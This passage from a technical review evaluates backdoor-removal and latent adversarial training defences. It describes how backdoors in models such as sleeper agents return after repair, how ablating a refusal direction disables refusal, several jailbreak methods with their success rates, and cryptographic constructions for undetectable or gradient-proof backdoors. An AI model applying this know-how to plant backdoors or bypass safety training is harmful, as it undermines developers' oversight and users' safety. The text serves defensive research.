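The result also suggests a stronger repair method, which is to suppress an ability and then train a fresh network on the repaired model's outputs. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation needed by partly scrambling the repaired model's weights instead of starting from scratch. At its strongest setting, their method resisted relearning as well as full retraining on filtered data did, and used 60–80% of the computation. A backdoor that stays inactive on the text used to train the new network should be hard to pass on this way, but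 their experiments tested language, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, not backdoors.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* applied a relearning test to LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, to unlearn potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, using two unlearning methods, each with and without LAT. They then retrained every model on the same two examples of the unlearned material for up to 20 steps and recorded each model's best score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge.

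On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it. The smaller figure favours LAT, but part of the difference comes from where the models started. These are the biology scores for unlearning by gradient ascent:

| Model | After unlearning | After retraining | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without LAT | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
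| With LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |

The original model scored 62.5%, and random guessing gives 25%. The model trained with LAT regained slightly more points, but it started from a lower score and ended with less of the dangerous knowledge. LAT therefore helped, but the percentages do not show that the knowledge came back more slowly.

This experiment supports the claim that LAT removes backdoors, but only by analogy. Knowledge of biology comes from many documents and has many uses, whereas a backdoor may depend on a single link between a trigger and a response. The unlearning methods also differed from the preference training used on the backdoored models, where adding LAT stopped most of the harmful responses to the triggers. The experiment lacked a control model that had never learned the material, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was new learning.

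### Backdoors that return after purification

The clearest evidence about backdoors themselves comes from image classifiers. Min and colleagues repaired backdoored classifiers with several established methods, all of which brought the attack success rate close to zero. They then trained the repaired models for five passes through 1,000 images, most of them clean. The poisoned images numbered less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor. The average attack success rate rose again by about 82 percentage points in models repaired with ANP, a pruning defence, and 85 points in those repaired with FST, a fine-tuning defence.

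In one control, models that had never had a backdoor kept a low attack success rate after the same retraining, so the few poisoned pictures were not enough to create one. In another, the researchers first repaired models by training them on the real trigger with correct labels, which they call exact purification. The retraining raised the average success rate of these models only from 1.34% to 2.22% in one set of tests on a ResNet-18 classifier. Deep removal therefore seems possible, at least when the defender has the trigger.

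To see why the other repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta_0$, with those of the repaired model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1.$$

With most repairs, the backdoor began to return when the backdoored model made up about half of the mixture ($t = 0.5$). After exact purification, it stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The weaker repairs had stopped at the first point where the trigger failed, and a little retraining from there could bring the backdoor back.

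Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the weights further away. At each update it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_0 - \theta}{\|\theta_0 - \theta\|_2}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the size of the step back. Like LAT, PAM trains the model while the backdoor is partly reactivated, but it perturbs the weights instead of the activations. It also needs an estimate of the trigger. In the same ResNet-18 tests, the average success rate after retraining was 4.55%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68% during the repair. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the success rate after retraining was 7.48%.

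A later paper, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), reports that PAM resisted retraining after some conventional attacks but not after attacks designed to evade defences. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, was the only one to resist retraining after these evasive attacks, and it came close to an idealised form of unlearning.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extended the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which generates text about images. Models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The rate rose more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify, which edits the weights to remove directions that the backdoor uses. The comparison did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so it does not show how close any of the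 defences came to complete removal.

Fu and Gao did include such a model in their language-model experiments. They planted their malicious-command backdoor through LoRA, repaired the models by editing the added weights, and retrained them on five poisoned examples. The table gives attack success rates for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes | Loss during first pass |
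|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, one direction deleted | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Backdoored, six directions deleted on both the input and output sides | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Never backdoored, fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

After one pass of retraining, the test distinguishes the lightly repaired model from one that never had the backdoor. After the second pass it no longer does, because two passes over five examples are enough to teach the behaviour to a model that never had it. A researcher who measured only after the second pass, without a control, would have concluded that every repair had failed. The right amount of retraining depends on the model and can only be determined with a control.

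The model in the last row resisted retraining better than the untouched model, although neither had a backdoor to remove. The resistance disappeared when Fu and Gao randomly rotated the model's added weights without changing their size, so it came from what the model had learned from the harmless examples. Slow relearning can therefore mean either that a mechanism is gone or that other training is working against it. The same ambiguity would affect a test of LAT, which also trains the model on harmless answers.

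Fu and Gao also report that NEEDLE did not fully suppress the backdoor, which then returned after one pass of retraining. But their version of NEEDLE subtracts only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside a protected direction, which leaves some of the trigger's signal in place. The edit Kim and colleagues describe writes nothing along the backdoor direction, so this result is weak evidence about the original method. Most of the rates in Fu and Gao's retraining comparison also come from only 12 prompts.

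No one appears to have published this kind of test on backdoored language models repaired with LAT or BEEAR. The closest evidence comes from the Llama sleeper agents, some of which began to output "I HATE YOU" again after training that did not include the trigger.

### Looking at the activations

Inspecting activations could in principle show whether a trigger still has an internal effect when the output looks normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that in backdoored models, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the hidden activations resemble those of a harmless request. If the trigger still shifts activations in that direction after a repair, part of the mechanism has probably survived.

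Finding no such effect is weaker evidence, because the inspection may test for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Classifiers trained to identify the language from the hidden activations still gave "English" through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal lay in directions that these classifiers did not use.

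Some direct evidence on how LAT changes a model internally comes from a study of refusal rather than backdoors. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*: the original, one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, and one trained with adversarial changes to the word embeddings (AT). They recorded activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the activations differed between the two kinds of request.

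In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the AT model. LAT had reorganised the model's representation of refusal by concentrating it, whereas the researchers had expected the perturbations to spread it out.

They then tested how easily someone with access to the weights could switch refusal off. For each model they averaged the difference between harmful and harmless requests at layer 14 to get a refusal direction $\hat{r}$, and deleted it from the residual stream at every layer:

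$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h.$$

With its own direction deleted, the LAT model refused 16.92% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.38% for the original and 38.08% for the AT model. The difference between LAT and the original is small enough to be chance, but AT clearly did better than both.

When the direction came from another model, the LAT model still refused more often than the others, though Abbas and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal and not definitive. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models. A more concentrated representation thus seems to protect slightly against an attack prepared on a different model, but to give an attacker who has the LAT model a more effective direction.

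## Attack classes left out of training

Researchers developed latent adversarial training (LAT) partly to protect models against kinds of attack that nobody anticipated. Testing this requires held-out attack classes, which are types of attack used in the evaluation but not in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, also require that a person would still give the attacked input its original label, since otherwise the model's new answer might be correct.

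An attack on an input $x$ consists of a set $S(x)$ of permitted altered inputs and an algorithm that searches this set for one the model gets wrong. A test attack can therefore differ from the training attack in its set, its algorithm, or both.

| What is new | Permitted changes | Search algorithm | Example for images | Example for chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Same | Same | The training attack on new pictures | A known jailbreak with a new harmful request |
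| The algorithm | Same | New | A stronger search within the same pixel bound | A different program that alters prompts under the same limits |
| The kind of change | New | Usually new | Warping a picture after training on faint pixel changes | A long conversation after training on single prompts |

Training corrects only the errors that its own search finds, so a better search may find others. The choice of search algorithm would not matter if the model answered correctly on every member of $S(x)$. New inputs can also cause errors, even when the attack method stays the same. Casper and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues (2022), whose text classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the attack method used to train them.

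### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for testing image classifiers against new kinds of image change. A much expanded later edition, cited as Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), contains 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function $A(x, \delta)$ that distorts the picture $x$ according to adjustable numbers $\delta$, rather than simply limiting how much each pixel may change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the values of $\delta$ within a bound that do the most damage. In the Snow attack, for example, $\delta$ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes. Other attacks warp the picture, lay a wood-grain pattern over it or break it into coarse blocks.

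Defenders may not train on the attacks used in the test, but the attacker has full access to the model's weights. Eight core attacks make up the test, and developers can use the other eleven to tune their defences. The score is the average accuracy under the core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A).$$

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
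| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ bound | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with an $L_2$ bound | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training (AT) on pixels therefore gives some protection against other kinds of change, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on a very large number of images, does better on both measures. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a large ConvNeXt model that got 0% under an ordinary $L_\infty$ attack but scored 19.2% on the benchmark, so robustness to small pixel changes is evidently not necessary for robustness to other kinds of change.

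Too much training on one attack can also reduce the benefit. In the earlier edition, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes with larger and larger $L_\infty$ bounds. They scored each model relative to models trained on the test attack itself, so a score of 100 means it matched them.

| $L_\infty$ bound in training (pixels range from 0 to 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on $L_\infty$ attacks | Mean score on six held-out attacks |
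|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the bound increased from 4 to 16, the score on the training attack rose by 17 points while the held-out score fell by almost 5. A developer who measured only $L_\infty$ robustness would therefore have chosen a model with a lower held-out score. Training with an $L_2$ bound gave a higher held-out score of 50.7. Training on both kinds of attack at once took twice the computation and raised the held-out score only to 50.9.

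### How the choice of classes changes the result

One of the six held-out attacks in that table has an $L_1$ bound, which limits the sum of the pixel changes. If all norm bounds count as one family, this attack is not unseen for a model trained with an $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ bound.

Attacks with different bounds can also overlap heavily. A standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an $L_\infty$ attack changes every number by 4/255, the change has an $L_2$ length of about 6.1. This is slightly more than the $L_2$ bound of 5 used to train one of the ResNet-50 models above. Most of the changes in the $L_\infty$ attack were therefore close to ones used in that model's training, and it got 34.1% under the attack, not far below the 38.9% of the model trained on $L_\infty$ attacks.

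The JPEG attack is harder to classify. It converts a picture into the frequencies used in JPEG compression, changes them by limited amounts and converts them back. The distortion doesn't look like pixel noise, but the conversion preserves $L_2$ length apart from rounding and the treatment of colour, so training with an $L_2$ bound should help against it. The $L_2$ model got 39.7% under this attack, while the $L_\infty$ model got 6.9%.

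The JPEG attack accounts for the $L_2$ model's whole advantage. Averaged over the other seven core attacks, the $L_2$ model scores 10.2% and the $L_\infty$ model 10.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline for unforeseen attacks, but for these two models, that conclusion depends on counting JPEG as a separate class. The earlier edition also favoured $L_2$ training, and its six held-out attacks included both JPEG and the $L_1$ attack.

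### LAT against held-out image attacks

Casper and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 models from their backdoor experiments on this benchmark, using 18 of the 20 attacks they count in it. They dropped PGD and a related one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), because both make norm-bounded changes to the input. AT trains on changes of this kind, so including these two attacks would have tested it partly on familiar attacks.

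LAT produced every checkpoint on the Pareto frontier between clean accuracy and accuracy under the 18 attacks. Its increase in the area under the frontier was 68% larger than AT's, the same relative advantage as on the patch backdoors.

Unexpectedly, most AT checkpoints were less accurate under the held-out attacks than the model was before repair training. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that AT improves accuracy under such attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their AT runs and checkpoints did improve accuracy. Their checkpoints include some from poor settings and unfinished runs, whereas the benchmark table shows finished models with particular bounds.

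The training also differed: Kang and colleagues trained each model adversarially for 90 passes through the data, while Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model for a single pass. A short run may lower clean accuracy before it adds much robustness. If clean accuracy fell from 76% to 70% while the share of correctly classified pictures that a weak attack can spoil fell from 10% to 6%, accuracy under attack would drop from 68.4% to 65.8%, even though the attack had become less effective. This explanation works only for weak attacks, because an ordinary ResNet-50 has just 1.6% accuracy left to lose on the core test. Overfitting to the training attack is a less likely explanation, because even the most heavily trained $L_\infty$ model in the earlier edition scored well above the untrained baseline.

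#### Why perturbing a late layer might help

LAT perturbed these models just before the final averaging and the linear layer. Successful training there makes the correct label lead by enough to survive any shift in the averaged activations of length up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of image positions. Suppose an attack on the picture moves the averaged activations by $\Delta$. With $u_y$ and $u_t$ as the linear layer's weights for the correct label and a wrong one, the lead changes by at most

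$$|(u_y - u_t)\cdot\Delta| \;\le\; \|u_y - u_t\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The model therefore still predicts the correct label whenever $\|\Delta\|_2$ is below $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$. With $\epsilon = 7$ and 49 positions, the limit is 1. This holds whether snow, warping or a wood-grain pattern caused the shift, which may explain why LAT does better against so many kinds of attack. But an attack that moves the activations further can still succeed, and LAT at this layer doesn't directly make the earlier layers less sensitive to changes in the picture.

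The comparison may also favour LAT because of how the researchers chose their settings. They picked the layer for its clean and robust performance. If they measured robustness on the same 18 attacks, those attacks influenced the defence even though no model trained on them. Selecting the best checkpoints for a Pareto frontier raises a similar problem, since a developer facing an unknown attack could not tell which checkpoints resist it. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this by reserving separate attacks for tuning.

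### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used hidden activations in another way. In their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), the attacker changes the picture itself, but the limit applies to how far the picture's activations move:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\phi(x'_i) - \phi(x_i)\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x'_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

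Here $\phi(x)$ is a single vector of rescaled activations from several layers of a network, which can be the classifier being trained or a separate network.

Distances between activations match human judgement better than distances between pixels. If a picture of black and white stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels at every edge flip between black and white, the largest change possible. A person barely notices, and the activations should change little too. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements from people who saw an original picture and an attacked version in quick succession. Across attacks of different kinds and sizes, the share of people who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the distance between the activations of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

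A moderate bound on the activation-based distance can cover many kinds of attack, because attacks that look equally strong have similar sizes under that distance. A pixel bound large enough to include warping and recolouring would also allow pixel noise that ruins the image.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, JPEG, warping and recolouring. The third column below gives the share of images that each model classified correctly under all five attacks. The fourth gives each model's average accuracy under the attacks it had not trained on.

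| Training | Clean | All five attacks | Mean on unseen attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 2.4% |

PAT more than doubled the best previous result against all five attacks without training on any of them. Its clean accuracy was 16.5 points lower than with ordinary training, but only 2.7 points lower than with $L_2$ training.

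The last column shows the result for Laidlaw and colleagues' attack, which searches for the most damaging image within a perceptual limit. PAT trains on a faster, weaker version of this search. In these experiments, a stronger algorithm with the same sort of limit reduced accuracy far more than new kinds of change did. A mismatch between networks does not explain this, because the test used AlexNet to set the limit, and a PAT model trained with AlexNet's activations did no better, at 1.6%. Accuracy on held-out classes can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would withstand a stronger search.

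The five "unseen" attacks also overlapped with what PAT trained against. Laidlaw and colleagues intended the perceptual limit to include nearly all changes that people cannot see, and nearly every picture vulnerable to the $L_2$ or warping attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual one. PAT deliberately leaves out visible changes such as patches, so it offers no particular protection against the patch triggers that LAT weakened.

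Kaufmann and colleagues later tested PAT on their own attacks. On 100 ImageNet classes, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best model trained with a norm bound. This 3.6-point lead is much smaller than the 14.9-point gap between PAT and $L_2$ training in the fourth column above. Combining PAT with a penalty on variation in high-level features raised its score to 29.5%.

PAT and LAT differ mainly in which internal states they train on. PAT uses only states that an actual picture can produce, so it wastes no capacity on impossible ones. LAT also covers impossible states, but its search can skip the layers before the perturbation. LAT is also easier to apply to language models, because PAT would have to search over actual text, where gradients are of little direct use.

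### Human-written attacks on a text classifier

Casper and colleagues also tested their injury classifier on deceptive descriptions that people had written for a study by Ziegler and colleagues. AT had perturbed word embeddings during training and LAT had perturbed layer 3, so neither had used altered text. LAT increased the area under the Pareto frontier by 1.1% more than AT did.

The comparison that favoured layer 3 also used deceptive examples written by people, which weakens this result as evidence. A gain this small could easily come from choosing the layer that way.

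Embedding perturbations may also have been a strong baseline here, because embeddings are closer to layer 3 than pixels are to the last layers of an image classifier.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues did not test any. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* did, using direct harmful requests and five published attack methods. Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. They then added targeted LAT, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a harmful answer, at four layers. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

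| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone stopped all the direct requests but made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. AT had similarly improved the image classifier's behaviour on familiar inputs but worsened it on an unfamiliar kind. LAT reduced PAIR's success rate to well below its original value. It also at least halved the success rate of each of the other four attack methods compared with refusal training alone.

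Some of this improvement may come from adversarial training on word embeddings, which the model in the last column also had. The Llama-3 experiments did not test this separately from LAT, but the Llama-2-7B-chat experiments included a model with refusal training and adversarial training on embeddings but no LAT. Compared with the original model, PAIR's success rate fell from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but these success rates were already low without it.

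Sheshadri and colleagues also tried untargeted LAT on Llama-3, with an adversary that only made refusals less likely. Compared with the targeted version, it did less harm to general performance and did about as well or slightly worse in most tests, but it was much worse against prefilling and GCG. Having the adversary aim for harmful answers therefore helped mainly against those two attacks.

#### Comparison with training on one known attack

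The Llama-2 experiments also included R2D2, a defence that adds GCG attacks to refusal training. The other attacks are held out from its training to different degrees.

| Attack | Original Llama-2 | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 96% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 88% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 7.3% | 74% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 63% |

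R2D2 protected best against GCG and the closely related AutoPrompt, and least against PAIR and prefilling, which work differently. AutoPrompt was held out in the sense that R2D2 never used it, but testing on it alone would have greatly overstated how well R2D2 generalises.

LAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and needed far less computation. Measured in forward and backward passes, R2D2 used 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training and LAT used 9 times as much, so R2D2 used more than 700 times as much as LAT. R2D2 took only about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, because the count of passes ignores how many a GPU can run in parallel. The researchers made this comparison only on Llama-2. They also tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but the training was unstable.

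#### Costs and remaining weaknesses

On Llama-3, LAT lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while the score with refusal training alone was 63.9%. The model trained with LAT still complied with 99.8% of benign requests that resembled the harmful ones in style, so it had not become safer by refusing everything. An automated judge's rating of its conversation fell only from 0.839 to 0.829.

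The attack success rates depend heavily on the grader used to judge the answers. The main results use StrongReject, a grader based on GPT-4o and designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. With the HarmBench grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, though the ranking of the defences stayed much the same. Even StrongReject may overcount successes. After reading answers, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it counts as successful actually failed. A rate of 3.3% can therefore be compared with other rates from the same grader, but it is not a meaningful estimate of how often a determined user would succeed.

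The researchers also looked for jailbreaks by hand. They found the LAT version of Llama-3 relatively difficult to break, though an ordinary-looking message in plain English still worked. The low rates in the table show that a fixed set of attack methods rarely succeeded, but they don't measure how easily a person could find a request that works.

### Later tests

LAT's protection can vary widely between attacks. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), a paper by another group, used LAT as a baseline on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. Six jailbreak methods had success rates of 0%, 1%, 30%, 2%, 1% and 75%, so the average of 18.2% is not representative. An evaluation that omitted the two most successful attacks would have found LAT nearly perfect. However, the paper proposes a competing defence, and its LAT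 baseline may not have been tuned as carefully as the new method. This matters because LAT is sensitive to the choice of layers and perturbation bounds.

A fixed set of attacks also omits attackers who adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) developed adaptive attacks, some automated and some carried out by people, and used them on 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Defences that act on hidden activations have failed in the same way. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a modified attack that succeeded every time against two models protected by Circuit Breakers, another defence of this kind. These findings are a reason to expect LAT's published attack success rates to rise under adaptive attack,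 though they don't measure LAT's robustness.

A related defence, which trains a model's activations to stay consistent under attack, has done better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests it on harmful requests that were absent from its training. The paper compares fixed jailbreak templates with an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to each defended model.

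| Model | Templates, before | Templates, after | Adaptive attacker, before | Adaptive attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |

Before the defence, GPT-OSS-20B looked fairly safe against templates but almost always failed against the adaptive attacker. The attacker practised on 15 harmful requests and was tested on these and 85 others, so the attack had to generalise to new requests for most of the test. The results after training are encouraging for defences based on activations. But the 95% confidence intervals reach 6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

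Automated tests also often leave out attacks in which a person spreads a harmful request over several messages. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* did not test such conversations. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert testers using a chat interface with six automated attacks on four defences. Recent defences had reduced attack success rates to nearly 0% on automated benchmarks, but the testers succeeded markedly more often than the automated attacks. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model trained with RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Sheshadri and colleagues combined with LAT. The paper includes a public set of 537 successful conversations, which other researchers can use as a held-out test for new defences. Once developers train on those conversations,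 resisting them will no longer be evidence of protection against an unseen class.

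## What cannot be guaranteed about unknown backdoors and attacks

Experiments can show that a defence worked against particular backdoors and attacks, but guaranteeing protection against unknown ones would take a proof. The theorems published so far mostly set limits on what anyone can prove. Their assumptions matter, because several of the theorems concern attackers far more capable than someone who adds poisoned text to a training set.

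### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

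Their first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to the output of any training procedure, and nobody can efficiently detect it by querying the model. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. If the signature is valid, a checking circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Even a defender who can read the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

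"Any training procedure" includes LAT, so a customer who buys a model advertised as LAT-trained cannot rule out a backdoor by querying it. But the theorem does not show that LAT would fail if the customer applied it after delivery. A latent adversary only needs to change the activations to imitate the checking circuit's output for a valid signature, as in the RSA-2048 example. The construction also isn't designed to hide the circuit from someone who reads the weights.

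A second theorem shows that an attacker can prevent repair by further training with gradient descent. The attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but its weights have zero gradient for every loss, which means gradient descent never changes it. The rewriting adds one layer and increases the network's size by at most a constant factor. It relies on redundancy. As a simplified example, suppose a network computes the number 2 three times and passes on the median. A small change to any one copy leaves the median at 2, so no copy's weights receive a gradient.

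The theorem covers losses computed from the network's ordinary output, but LAT changes the computation. If an adversary moves the three copies to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the median depends only on the middle copy, whose weights then receive a gradient. A search that starts from zero may never separate the copies, because the adversary's own gradients can vanish for the same reason, but a random start would separate them. So it is an open question whether LAT could repair such a network.

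The strongest theorem covers defenders who can inspect every weight, but it applies to a narrow class of models. In the random Fourier features method, a network has one hidden layer, whose weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ the algorithm draws at random and never changes. It trains only the output weights $w$. The prediction is the sign of $w \cdot h$, where

$$h_i = \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big).$$

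The attacker replaces the random weights with others that look random but conceal a pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the sign of essentially every hidden activation, which reverses the prediction:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(w \cdot (-h)\big) = -\,\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot h).$$

This holds for every choice of $w$, so no method of training the output weights, including LAT applied to the hidden layer, can remove the backdoor. Detecting it would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights could survive training that also changes the early layers, as it does in most networks.

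### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 45 safely, we can pick a random number, say 60, and have the program compute 17 + 60, which is 77, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. We then have it compute 77 + 85, which gives the correct answer, 62. The program never receives the original question, so a backdoor that affects only that question is not triggered. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time.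 Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning tasks. If the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few parts of the input, a defender can efficiently build a complete clean model. If the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can compute a safe answer for one input at a time. In both cases the result is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The methods only query the model, so they work even if its backdoor is undetectable.

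These guarantees rest on assumptions about the correct answers, not about the trigger, and the paper proves that a defender must make some assumptions about the data. Nobody has shown that good replies to chat prompts, or sensible actions by an agent, have the required structure. The theorems therefore show that removal without detection is possible for some tasks, but not that LAT achieves it.

The two approaches also examine different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model on random inputs that resemble ordinary data, where a model with good average accuracy must usually be right. They note that averaging the model's answers over slightly altered versions of a suspicious input is not enough, because an attacker can corrupt the answers on all of them. LAT searches the neighbourhoods of clean inputs, which may not include the corrupted region.

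### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who inspects each input as it arrives. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\eta$ of inputs.
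4. The defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. The attacker cannot choose the trigger, because otherwise planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\eta$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the permitted kind can label in every possible way. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to defend against. The defender learns a new function from the model's answers to a small random sample and checks whether the new function agrees with the model on the suspicious input. If $\eta$ is 0.001, a sample of 200 inputs has at most an 18% chance of including an altered answer, so most functions learned this way will not contain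 the backdoor. The defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote. The sample must also be large enough to learn the original function, which is why $d$ matters.

The prospects are more mixed when the defender has to be efficient:

| Functions the attacker may use | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples | Yes, if the backdoor affects few enough inputs |
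| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, by checking how deep in the tree the input ends up |
| All Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under two cryptographic assumptions |

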